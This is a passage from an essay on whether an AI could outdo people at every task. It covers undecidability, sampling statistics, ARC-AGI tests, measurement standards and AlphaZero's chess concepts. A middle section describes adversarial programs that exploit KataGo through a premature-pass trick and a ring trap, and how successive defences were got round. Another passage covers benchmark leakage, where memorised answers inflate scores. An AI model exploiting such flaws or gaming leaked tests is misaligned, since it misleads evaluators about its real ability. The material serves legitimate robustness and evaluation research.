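Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Alfonseca and colleagues misapplied Rice's theorem. The theorem covers what a program computes, not how it does so. For instance, we can decide whether a program has exactly twelve internal states by counting them. Fox thinks intelligence depends partly on how a program computes, because speed matters. People would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to give the same answer to each query. Two programs can give identical outputs at very different speeds, so a property that includes a time limit falls outside Rice's theorem. Fox doesn't claim that such a property must be decidable, only that nobody has proved that intelligence is undecidable.

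Fox is right about the theorem, but a time limit doesn't help much with the universal claim. Imagine an endless numbered series of questions and a fast program that answers all of them correctly. Now alter the program so that, on question *n*, it first runs another program, T, for *n* steps. If T has stopped by then, the altered program gives a wrong answer, and otherwise it answers as before. It is still fast, and it is right about every question only if T never stops. So no general procedure can recognise programs that are both fast and always right. If the list of questions is finite and each has a time limit, the difficulty disappears, because the tester can run the program on all of them.

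Like Turing's theorem about halting, Rice's theorem does not rule out proving things about a particular program. CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies risks to human survival, made this its main objection to Alfonseca and colleagues. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of an entirely predictable program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Engineers have proved far more complicated programs correct, including an operating system.

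Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this, saying that methods of proving that a program is correct work only for very restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that a superintelligence's builders could design it not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary either.

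Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard such questions are, but people have since settled a case that was open when they wrote. A busy beaver is a program for a very simple computer that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can, and then stops. No general procedure can recognise busy beavers. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that about 40 programs with five internal states remained unresolved, because everyone believed they ran forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case by working on particular programs, and a computer checked the proof. Larger programs remain out of reach.

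In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced a proof that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, and they had a program that could always get at least a draw. We therefore know, without relying on a sample of games, that no person can ever beat it. But the proof was possible because the rules of checkers define exactly what counts as winning. Nobody has an equally exact definition of comforting a widow well, so anyone attempting a similar proof for that task wouldn't know what to prove.

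### What 300 successes show

For most tasks, then, a tester has to rely on samples. Suppose she draws 300 tasks at random from a list of 100,000 and finds that the AI does at least as well as the best person on every one. If the AI would do worse on 1% of the tasks on the list, the chance of drawing none of those would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and if the share were higher, the chance would be even smaller. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the AI would do worse than the best person on no more than about 1% of the list. The 95% means that testers who use this method will set the upper limit too low no more than about one time in 20.

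If every test succeeds, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, an approximation called the rule of three. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 successes, and a limit of one in a million would require about three million.

Even 1% of 100,000 tasks is 1,000 tasks. So the AI could get a perfect score on the sample while there are hundreds of tasks at which somebody does better, and a single such task would make the universal claim false. To be 95% confident that the list contains no failures, the tester would have to test 95,000 tasks, because a smaller sample would miss a single failure more than 5% of the time.

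The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace approached the problem differently in the eighteenth century, by asking how likely a run of successes is to continue. His rule assumes that, before any testing, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This assumption is called a uniform prior. After *n* successes and no failures, the probability that the next *m* attempts all succeed is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For an AI with 1,000 successes behind it, the rule gives these results:

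| Further tasks | Probability that it succeeds at all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% |
| 9,000 | 10.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| no limit | 0 |

The AI will almost certainly succeed at the next task and has about even odds of completing another thousand without a failure. The probability that it will never fail is zero, and would still be zero even after a billion successes.

This result comes from the prior, not from the AI. If every success rate is assumed to be equally likely at the start, the probability that the rate is *exactly* 100% is zero, and no evidence can raise it. Someone who instead starts with a 10% probability that the AI is perfect, and spreads the other 90% evenly over all the success rates, will be 99.1% sure that it is perfect after 1,000 successes. Someone who starts at one in a million and spreads the rest evenly will end at about 0.1%, so the same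 evidence can leave two reasonable people almost certain of opposite conclusions.

Both methods also assume that the tester draws tasks at random from a defined set. "Every task" is not a defined set, because nobody has a list of all tasks and people can divide the same activities into tasks in different ways, as with the mathematics and cooking tests. Without a list, the tester cannot draw tasks at random, and "the failure rate" has no definite meaning.

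In practice, testers choose tasks that are quick to set and easy to mark, such as multiple-choice questions or programming problems. If an AI succeeds on 3,000 of these, testers learn a good deal about how it would do on similar questions, but nothing about whether it can fry an egg. Similar tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. For example, translating 300 business letters from French into German is closer to passing one test than 300.

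Even a random sample can miss a whole kind of work. If 1% of the tasks on the list are manual, a sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of including none of them, and the test would then not show that an AI with no hands fails them all. Comparing the AI with people adds to the expense, because to record a success the tester also has to find and test the best person at that task.

### Programs that beat professionals and lose to a trick

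A good record can mislead when the tester samples the wrong opponents, as happened in the board game Go. The program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, published in 2019, is stronger still, and many professionals and enthusiasts have used it to practise and to analyse their games. Nobody seems to have noticed anything seriously wrong with it for about three years.

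In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, which they call an adversary, to play repeatedly against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that wasn't looking ahead. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing at the wrong time, after which the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

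They trained another adversary against the repaired version, and it found a much more interesting flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually rates its own chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. How often the adversary wins depends on how far KataGo looks ahead, which Wang and colleagues measure by the number of search steps before each move:

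| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| repaired | none | 100% of 1,048 games |
| repaired | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| original | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| original | 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and with ten million it needs over an hour for each move on a good home computer. The adversary beats KataGo but isn't a good Go player, since human amateurs beat it.

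One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anybody. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several more of the strongest Go programs. Ordinary players can easily learn the defence, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that even novices can be told how to avoid the trap.

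KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trap was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a new version using only 32 search steps. But after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the new version with 4,096 steps.

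Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. They found ways round all of them:

- **More training on known traps.** A new adversary won 56% of its games against KataGo's version of May 2024, even with 65,536 search steps per move. Another beat the version of December 2023 with a completely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of the time at 512 steps.
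- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. A freshly trained adversary then won 81% of its games against it at 512 steps, with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.
- **A different kind of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of professional strength on a design called a vision transformer. It fell into the same ring trap.

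The defences did increase the computing needed to find a winning attack, especially when the program searched further ahead. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this sort could put that amount of computing beyond anyone's reach. Even then, the program might still have flaws that would take too much computing to find.

A person who beats KataGo nine times out of ten does better than the program in their games, even if he wins with a trick, because the rules of Go decide who wins. The ring and Gödel_program both target a particular opponent, but nobody designed the game of Go to defeat KataGo. The program incorrectly evaluates some positions that amateurs can read correctly, and other Go programs share this weakness.

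A random sample of games against professionals would not have revealed any of this, because professionals don't build such rings. ELF OpenGo's 20 wins were good evidence of how it would do against opponents who play as those four did, but not of how it would do against others.

### Searching for tasks that are easy for people

Deliberately searching for failures is a better way to test a claim that one failure would refute than random sampling, which estimates how often a system fails. Maguire and colleagues propose a similar approach for conversation, an open competition with large prizes for expert teams that can expose a machine. Human questioners can ask unpredictable questions that each build on the previous answer, so a machine can't rely on disconnected pieces of knowledge.

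François Chollet has turned the search into a criterion for AGI, which in his view will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion has a great advantage over averages because it doesn't require a list of all tasks or a set of weights.

Chollet published a set of test puzzles on this principle in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1, and the ARC Prize Foundation has continued the series. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". In the first two versions, a player sees a few examples of an input and the matching output, works out the rule, and applies it to a new input. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) recounts how progress on each version exposed that version's limitations and led to the next. With limited computing resources, the winning team in the 2024 competition scored 55.5%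 on ARC-AGI-1, and the 2025 winner scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small, turn-based, game-like environments. The player, whether a person or an AI, gets no instructions. To win, they have to work out the goal and how the environment works by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the test also compares how many actions people and AI systems need to win.

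According to ARC Prize, people can solve all of the test's environments, whereas the best AI system scored about half a percent when the test came out. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later, in September, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

Like the AI that scored seven on every test, Astra could beat the median person on a level and still lose to the best one. Astra also did no better than the median on 4% of levels. Even that small share would refute the universal claim if fair retests confirmed that people do better there.

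Astra received two overall scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, because ARC Prize ran the same model with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the model each new observation and carries out the action the model chooses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats models from all companies alike. It scored 99.9% with a harness containing an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests, so the model can continue from the thinking it did on earlier turns.

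Which score is fairer depends on what is being compared. The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, and ARC Prize uses it for that purpose. For a comparison with people, the adapter is arguably fairer, since the human players could remember what they had just been thinking. But OpenAI designed the adapter, and a buyer who uses Astra without it won't get the higher performance. A claim that "Astra" exceeds people at this test is incomplete if it leaves out which software was used with the model.

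ARC Prize warns that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't proof of AGI. Whether Astra is AGI became a public dispute. By Chollet's criterion, when AI beats one test, researchers must look for another. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people a "moving target" that requires new versions as AI improves. Turing expected much the same in 1951, when he wrote that he could offer no comfort to people who hoped that some human characteristic would remain impossible to imitate.

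People are also poor at predicting which tests AI will keep failing. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no chess-only program would ever beat a champion, because he thought good chess required general intelligence. He imagined that a program able to beat everyone might tell its opponent it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Programs that could only play chess eventually beat champions.

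Chollet's criterion has two weaknesses as a standard for the universal claim. It concerns tasks that are *easy* for people, so an AI could meet it and still write worse novels than the best novelists. It also depends on how hard people search. KataGo's users found no serious flaw for three years, and Wang and colleagues found one after training a program to look for it. If designers stopped finding suitable tasks, there might be none left, or the designers might only have run out of ideas, money or patience.

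### Leaked questions and faulty ones

Everything so far assumes that the AI hasn't seen the questions before and that the tester marks the answers correctly. Audits in 2026 showed that both assumptions can be wrong, even for tests that the whole industry uses.

Maguire and colleagues point out that a machine with a leaked copy of a test can pass by storing the right responses. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and their answers. If an AI passes 300 tasks but saw 200 of them in training, only the other 100 are evidence about new tasks, and the 95% limit on its failure rate rises from about 1% to about 3%. If the tester doesn't know how many tasks it saw, she can't calculate a limit.

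SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, had both defects. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit, which the technology site The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. They also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. Some of the models' apparent failures were therefore correct solutions marked wrong.

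Such errors can also make a very high score suspicious. If a check requires a detail that isn't in the problem, a competent programmer will often fail it, but a system that has had access to the official solution will pass. A score close to 100% could then mean that the system has memorized the answers.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, also had to correct FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. It found errors in 42% of all the problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% for Astra on that tier.

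Even a perfect score on 43 error-free problems that the AI had not seen would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 6.7% on others of the same kind, at 95% confidence. Experts need a long time to write such problems, and the many errors suggest that checking them takes a long time too. As AI improves, testers need harder questions to find its failures and more of them to show that failures are rare. Harder questions take longer to write and are more likely to have mistakes in their answer keys.

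## Do people set the standard by which the comparison is made?

People choose most of the tasks on which AI systems compete with humans, decide what counts as success, and usually write the answer key, the reference answers for marking. Maguire and colleagues think the dependence on people goes deeper than the design of tests. In their view, humanity as a whole sets the standard for doing a task well, so nobody can meaningfully say that machines do it better than humanity. As numbered premises, their argument runs:

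1. Saying that one performance is better than another requires a success criterion, a rule for what counts as doing the task well.
2. Humanity as a whole sets that criterion. Speakers of a language decide what counts as a good translation into it, and people likewise decide what counts as good driving and even as correct logic.
3. By that criterion, a machine can do better than the average person, or than any particular person.
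4. Humanity as a whole can't fall short of a criterion that it sets itself.
5. Therefore a machine can be better than any given person, but "better than humanity" isn't well defined.

If a calculator gives 13 as the sum of 7 and 5, people call it faulty rather than change their idea of addition.

Maguire and colleagues then sort questions about machines into those that have a useful answer and those that don't:

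| Question | Useful answer? | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can machines translate better than humans? | no | people as a group decide what is linguistically correct |
| Can machines translate better than the average bilingual person? | yes | a larger or more skilled group can judge both |
| Do chess programs play better than any human? | yes, they do | the programs have much higher ratings |
| Are machines as good as humans at chess? | no | people keep improving the programs, so humanity knows more about chess than any program does |

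For the third question they cite Komodo, a chess program that could reach more than 3,300 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. That was about 450 points above any human then playing. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated that far below an opponent can expect about 7% of the points in a match.

"Any human" means each person separately, while "humans" in the last row means humanity as a whole, including everything it may yet work out, so the last two questions don't conflict. The reason in the last row is a separate argument about what people know, not about who sets the standard. Maguire and colleagues don't conclude from either argument that people are superior. They call claims of ultimate human superiority "useless intuitions" and would rather ask how useful a machine is at a particular job.

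### Choosing the task, setting the criterion, judging the result

People invented chess, chose it as a test for machines, and made checkmate the criterion for winning, but they don't judge each result. Checkmate ends the game even if every spectator thinks the loser played better. Chess is an outcome-settled task, meaning that rules or events fix the result whatever any judge thinks. Forecasting is another, because a forecast of rain is right or wrong depending on whether it rains.

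In stand-up comedy, people choose the task and set the criterion, and an audience also has to judge every performance. If nobody finds a routine funny, nothing else could make it a success. Comedy is a judgement-settled task, because doing it well means, at least partly, that people judge it well done.

The choice of tasks affects how much a machine's victories mean. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note that researchers conventionally call a problem "solved" when a system working alone beats a human baseline. They argue that this habit steers developers towards replacing people, and would like more tests of how well people and AI work together. Such tests are rare partly because recruiting people costs far more than running a program on a fixed set of questions. A list of solved problems therefore partly reflects what was cheap to test. People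 can still lose at a task they chose, though, as Ana would if she picked chess and the machine checkmated her.

Success at many tasks depends partly on outcomes and partly on people's judgement. If a translator turns "10 milligrams" into "100 milligrams" in a medicine leaflet, the translation is wrong even if every reader admires it, but the quality of a translated pun depends on whether readers enjoy it. Driving can be measured by outcomes such as collisions, but Maguire and colleagues point out that people also have to decide whom a driverless car should endanger when a crash is unavoidable, and there is no obvious way to write human morals into software.

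Logic and arithmetic fit badly with Maguire and colleagues' argument that humanity as a whole cannot make a mistake relative to a machine. In 1873 the mathematician William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, and for about 70 years nobody noticed an error. In the 1940s D. F. Ferguson recalculated π with the help of a mechanical desk calculator and found that Shanks had gone wrong at the 528th place. People had set the standard by defining π as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. That definition fixed every digit, so everyone who relied on Shanks's incorrect digits was wrong by a standard people had set.

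The 528th digit was wrong before anyone accepted the correction. Maguire and colleagues could reply that a person used the calculator and other people decided to trust the result. That is true, but it only concerns who accepted the correction.

### Can a standard be wrong?

The fourth premise, that humanity can't fall short of its own standard, resembles an old puzzle about measurement. From 1889 until 1960, a platinum-iridium bar near Paris defined the metre. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* that one can state neither that this bar is one metre long nor that it isn't. People measure a desk by comparing it, in effect, with the bar, but they would learn nothing by comparing the bar with itself. If humanity is the standard for translation in the same way, asking whether humanity translates well is equally pointless.

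Wittgenstein may not have believed the claim. Müller (2023), in *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre*, argues that Wittgenstein used the bar only to illustrate a point about names and never returned to it. The philosopher Saul Kripke rejected the claim in *Naming and Necessity*. He held that the bar was one metre long but might not have been, since somebody could have heated it and made it longer. In his view, people used the bar to pick out a length and called that length a metre, so the word still refers to that length if the bar's own length changes.

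Kripke's account suggests a reply to Maguire and colleagues. People may have fixed what "translation" means by pointing to what human translators do, but it doesn't follow that human translators will always do it best, any more than the metre bar must always stay the same length. *The illusion of intransitive measurement* objects that Kripke's account has no substantive connection with real measurement, which consists of repeated comparisons. But the history of real measurement counts even more strongly against the fourth premise.

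Two of the three people who wrote the 2020 argument had already studied that history in *On the Measurability of Measurement Standards* (Maguire and Maguire, 2018). They imagine a dictator who declares the length of his beard to be the standard of length. Bridges might fall down and ships might sink. People could object to the beard, even though it had been decreed the standard, because they want measurements for a purpose, such as predicting whether a desk will fit through a door. A good standard therefore has to be stable. The makers of the metre bar chose a hard alloy, gave the bar an X-shaped cross-section so that it would twist less, and later specified the air pressure and supports to use when measuring it.

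Scientists have also found official standards lacking. In 1988 they took the metal cylinder that defined the kilogram out of its vault to compare it with the national copies, and found that it had become lighter relative to them by about half a microgram a year. The scientists responsible for the cylinder concluded that it was losing mass, even though by definition it still weighed exactly one kilogram and the copies must have been gaining mass. An international conference had already given up the metre bar in 1960, because it did not define the metre "with an accuracy adequate for the present needs of metrology". Since 2019 no physical object has defined any of the basic units.

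Maguire and Maguire conclude that a measurement standard is useful only if some better system could show it to be lacking. This account is persuasive, and it undermines the later argument. People want a medicine leaflet translated so that patients take the right dose. If patients made fewer mistakes with a machine's translation than with the one expert translators preferred, the experts' opinion would prove to be a poor standard, like the kilogram that lost mass. If nothing could ever show human opinion to be lacking, it would not be a useful standard, just as the dictator's beard is not.

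A defender could answer that some tasks have no purpose outside human opinion. A joke is meant to amuse people, so the audience's amusement is itself the measure of success, and no more accurate measure exists that could correct it.

### Judgements that track a fact and judgements that make it one

The philosopher Crispin Wright has proposed a way to separate such cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, he starts from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it. But Socrates thinks the gods love the action because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks it is pious because they love it.

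Wright generalises the example by replacing the gods with a suitable human judge. In his version, a thing has a certain quality if and only if the judge, under good conditions, judges that it does. A statement of this form may hold for both "square" and "red", but for different reasons. A careful observer judges a table square because it is already square, and she could be mistaken even under perfect conditions. On Wright's account, the best judgements about colour can't be wrong, because they help to determine what counts as red.

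Only a "best" judgement settles the question. For colour, this means that the observer has normal eyesight and good light, pays attention, and understands the word "red". She must also have no doubt that all these conditions hold.

Judgements about checkmate are like judgements about squareness. If everyone in the hall missed a legal escape, the position was never checkmate, and a program could correct them all. Being funny is more like being red. If well-informed, attentive people who understand the language consistently find a joke dull, a machine can't show that it is funny to people. The fourth premise is most plausible for properties like being funny, though it applies only to people's best judgements, since a tired audience that misses a reference can be wrong about a joke.

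Getting people's best judgement can also spoil the thing they are judging. The Encyclopedia describes a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in a dark room, which turns green when somebody turns on the light to see its colour properly. Similarly, a comedy routine that works in a crowded club may get few laughs from ten people with marking sheets, and the tester would learn little about how funny it was in the club.

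Even where success is whatever people judge it to be, people needn't be the best at achieving it. A football referee decides whether a goal counts, but that doesn't make him the best striker. An audience decides whether comedians are funny, but most of its members couldn't write five minutes of good material. Humanity includes comedians as well as audiences, so a machine has to be compared with the comedians. If audiences who didn't know who wrote the jokes consistently laughed more at a machine's than at those of any comedian or team of writers, the machine would have beaten people at writing jokes by their own standard.

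Under the fourth premise, humanity is a single thing that both judges and performs. Humanity as a whole may be unable to misjudge what amuses people, but it can fail at performing a task, like anyone else. Maguire and colleagues accept a comparison with the average bilingual person because a larger or more skilled group can judge it. A comparison with the best translator alive, or the best team of fifty, can also be judged, since plenty of competent readers remain. Even if every translator in the world took part, each could judge passages that others had translated, and might prefer the machine's version to her own.

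Maguire and colleagues are right that "humanity as a whole" is too vague to serve as the reference class if it includes whatever anybody may invent in the future. Genewein and colleagues dealt with the problem by specifying the group's size, its time limit and the year of its technology. Once somebody has specified the group, the question has an answer, even if it is hard to find.

If what counts as funny depends on people's best judgement, a machine can't judge humour better than people, because it is wrong whenever it disagrees with that judgement. It might predict the public's reaction more accurately than any critic, but at best it would match that reaction perfectly, which is a tie, and dominance allows ties. Having the final say is closer to the tasks that only a human can do, because it depends on who the judge is rather than how well she performs.

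### Does improving a program show that people know more?

The argument about chess in the table's last row also applies to Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Less than two years later, a new version from the same company, AlphaGo Zero, beat the old one by 100 games to none. Maguire and colleagues infer that if humanity can still improve on the best Go program, it must have knowledge of Go that the program lacks.

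Sometimes this is right. The people who learned to trap KataGo in a ring of stones knew something about Go that KataGo didn't. But AlphaGo Zero's developers improved on AlphaGo by changing how the program learned, and the new program found better moves by playing against itself. The developers needed to know more about building Go programs, but they didn't need to know more about Go than AlphaGo did.

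The inference also stops working when a program can't improve. Maguire and colleagues say nobody can determine when a chess program has reached that point, but Schaeffer's checkers program is known to have reached it, because it provably never loses. Further work could make it quicker, or better at exploiting weak opponents, but couldn't make it harder to beat. By Maguire and colleagues' test, there is no longer any reason to think that humanity knows more than this program about how to avoid losing.

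### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Maguire and colleagues also claim that machines never give information to humanity as a whole, because they only recycle what people have put into them. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, is a difficult case for this view. It learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its neural network. It had arrived at ideas that people took centuries to develop, so a concept's presence in a machine doesn't show that a person put it there.

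In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the network that people *didn't* have. When AlphaZero plans a move, it compares many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers searched the network's internal activity along preferred and rejected continuations for simple patterns that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept, even though they couldn't yet say what it meant.

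They then filtered the candidates. First, they tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using example positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles, then took part in an experiment with three phases:

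1. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles for each concept.
2. He or she saw the same puzzles again, together with the continuations that AlphaZero preferred. Nobody explained or named the concepts.
3. He or she solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four did better on the new puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
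|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack a knight and tempt the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour is useful, although it looks like a waste of time, because the pawn's advance weakens the black king. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. White is better after this exchange, even though it gives up nine points for six by the usual count. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was. Grandmasters described ideas in the puzzles as "something new" and "not natural".

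The experiment was small. Of the 13 concepts tested, the grandmasters improved on eight, did equally well on three and worse on two. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. Schut and colleagues also say that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that saw surprising solutions unrelated to the concepts would have helped separate these explanations. So the study gives only moderate evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts.

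The work on AlphaZero is stronger evidence against the claim that humanity learns nothing from machines. The continuations AlphaZero chose were new to some of the best players in history, and the researchers who extracted the concepts hadn't known them either. There is no sign that anyone had already had these ideas, though someone may have. Maguire and colleagues could reply that people built AlphaZero, so whatever it finds is a product of human work. By the same reasoning, a physicist's discoveries would belong to her old teachers. The reply also makes the claim impossible to refute, since it would credit humanity with everything any machine found.

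The marking also used a machine's answers to judge world champions, since a puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. Maguire and colleagues predict that people will never accept a machine as the ultimate authority on what is logically correct. Chess players haven't accepted one in chess either, where the rules of the game have the final authority over both people and programs. Players trust strong programs because those programs win, and would stop trusting one in a position where it lost, as KataGo did in Go against the ring trap.

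### AI's part in improving AI

If people's ability to improve programs showed that they knew more than the programs, it would matter how much of the improving people did themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

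The companies measured all this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. The amount of code is also a poor guide to who had the ideas, since a person may write a short instruction and let the model write a thousand lines. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. The figures don't show that AI could improve itself without people. But if a team of people and AI systems builds a better program, that shows at most that the *team* knew something the old program didn't. Maguire and colleagues would need to show that the people supplied that knowledge.

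### Tasks for which people have no concepts

So far people have at least understood the machine's goal. A far more capable system might do things for which people have no concepts, and it is unclear how they could then set a standard. The computer scientist Conitzer explains in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that examples are hard to find because a human writer can't describe an option that no human could think of. He therefore imagines ants that have somehow got humans to serve their interests.

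In one of his stories, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colonies, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. In other stories, a fungus kills the ants. If the humans may act only in ways that ants recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't develop a drug.

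Conitzer's stories are about how people could give sensible instructions to a superintelligent AI, but they also bear on standards. The ants can't judge whether a drug is well designed, but if they can tell a living colony from a dead one, they have a criterion for success, and humans with a drug would meet it better than any ant. People can likewise judge the outcome of a task by a standard they understand, even when they don't understand the method.

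The difficulty is greater when people can't understand the result either. In Conitzer's last story, humans send some ants into space at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. A council has decided that the ants would probably want this if they understood it. Conitzer doubts that there is an answer to what they would want, since ants that could understand the trip would be very different creatures. If success means doing what the ants would judge good, there may be no fact about whether the humans succeeded.

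Wright's account leads to a similar conclusion. His conditions for a best judgement include having the concept in question, so people who lack the concept can't make the judgement that would constitute success. A judgement-settled task therefore can't lie entirely beyond human concepts if people are the judges. Machines might have something like comedy that only other machines could appreciate. People would do badly at it, but their failure would show as little about ability in general as the exclusion of machines from a race for humans.

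The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could make sense of a wholly alien way of thinking. In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, he argued that if we couldn't translate any of a creature's apparent speech into our language, we would have no good reason to regard it as speech. Similarly, if people could make no sense of anything a machine did, they would have no reason to say that it was doing a task, let alone doing it well. But Davidson's argument is most convincing when people understand nothing, and it doesn't rule out a machine that people mostly understand but that has some concepts they can't learn.

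Nobody knows whether some concepts are beyond human understanding. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the chess study, describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The grandmasters' results support this only for the concepts they saw, and the researchers had kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn. Conitzer thinks there may be things that people can never properly understand. He suggests quantum physics as a case near the limit, because a century of work has brought little progress towards an intuitive grasp of it.

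Tasks beyond all human concepts can't refute the claim that an AI exceeds people at every task, because no person could do them better than the AI. At most, such tasks would add to the AI's lead. People might still recognise a good result, as ants might recognise a living colony. If they couldn't, they would have no way to tell success from failure.

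## Can people check work that they could not have done?

People can often check an answer that they could never have found. Anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051, but someone given only 8,051 has to search for its factors. If she divides by each prime in turn, she reaches 83 on her 23rd attempt. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes almost instantly, yet nobody has published a method by which an ordinary computer could recover the primes from their product in a realistic time.

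A verifier (the person or program that checks a result) also doesn't need to know the best possible answer to decide which of two answers is better. Suppose Ana and an AI each plan a delivery route through the same 60 towns. It is very hard to find the shortest route, and generally also very hard to prove that a route is the shortest. But if the AI's route is 940 kilometres long and Ana's is 960, anyone who can add up the distances can tell that the AI did better, even if they couldn't have planned either route.

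Some answers contain nothing that a weaker verifier can inspect. When a chess program finds checkmate in two moves, a beginner can confirm it by going through every reply, but if the output is only that White is slightly better, she can't check that without being a strong player herself.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians have traditionally accepted a proof after experts read it and agreed with it. Lean, a programming language for writing out proofs, lets a computer do part of this work. The author writes every step in Lean, and a checking program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Applying these rules takes no mathematical insight, so the program can check a proof that it could not have found.

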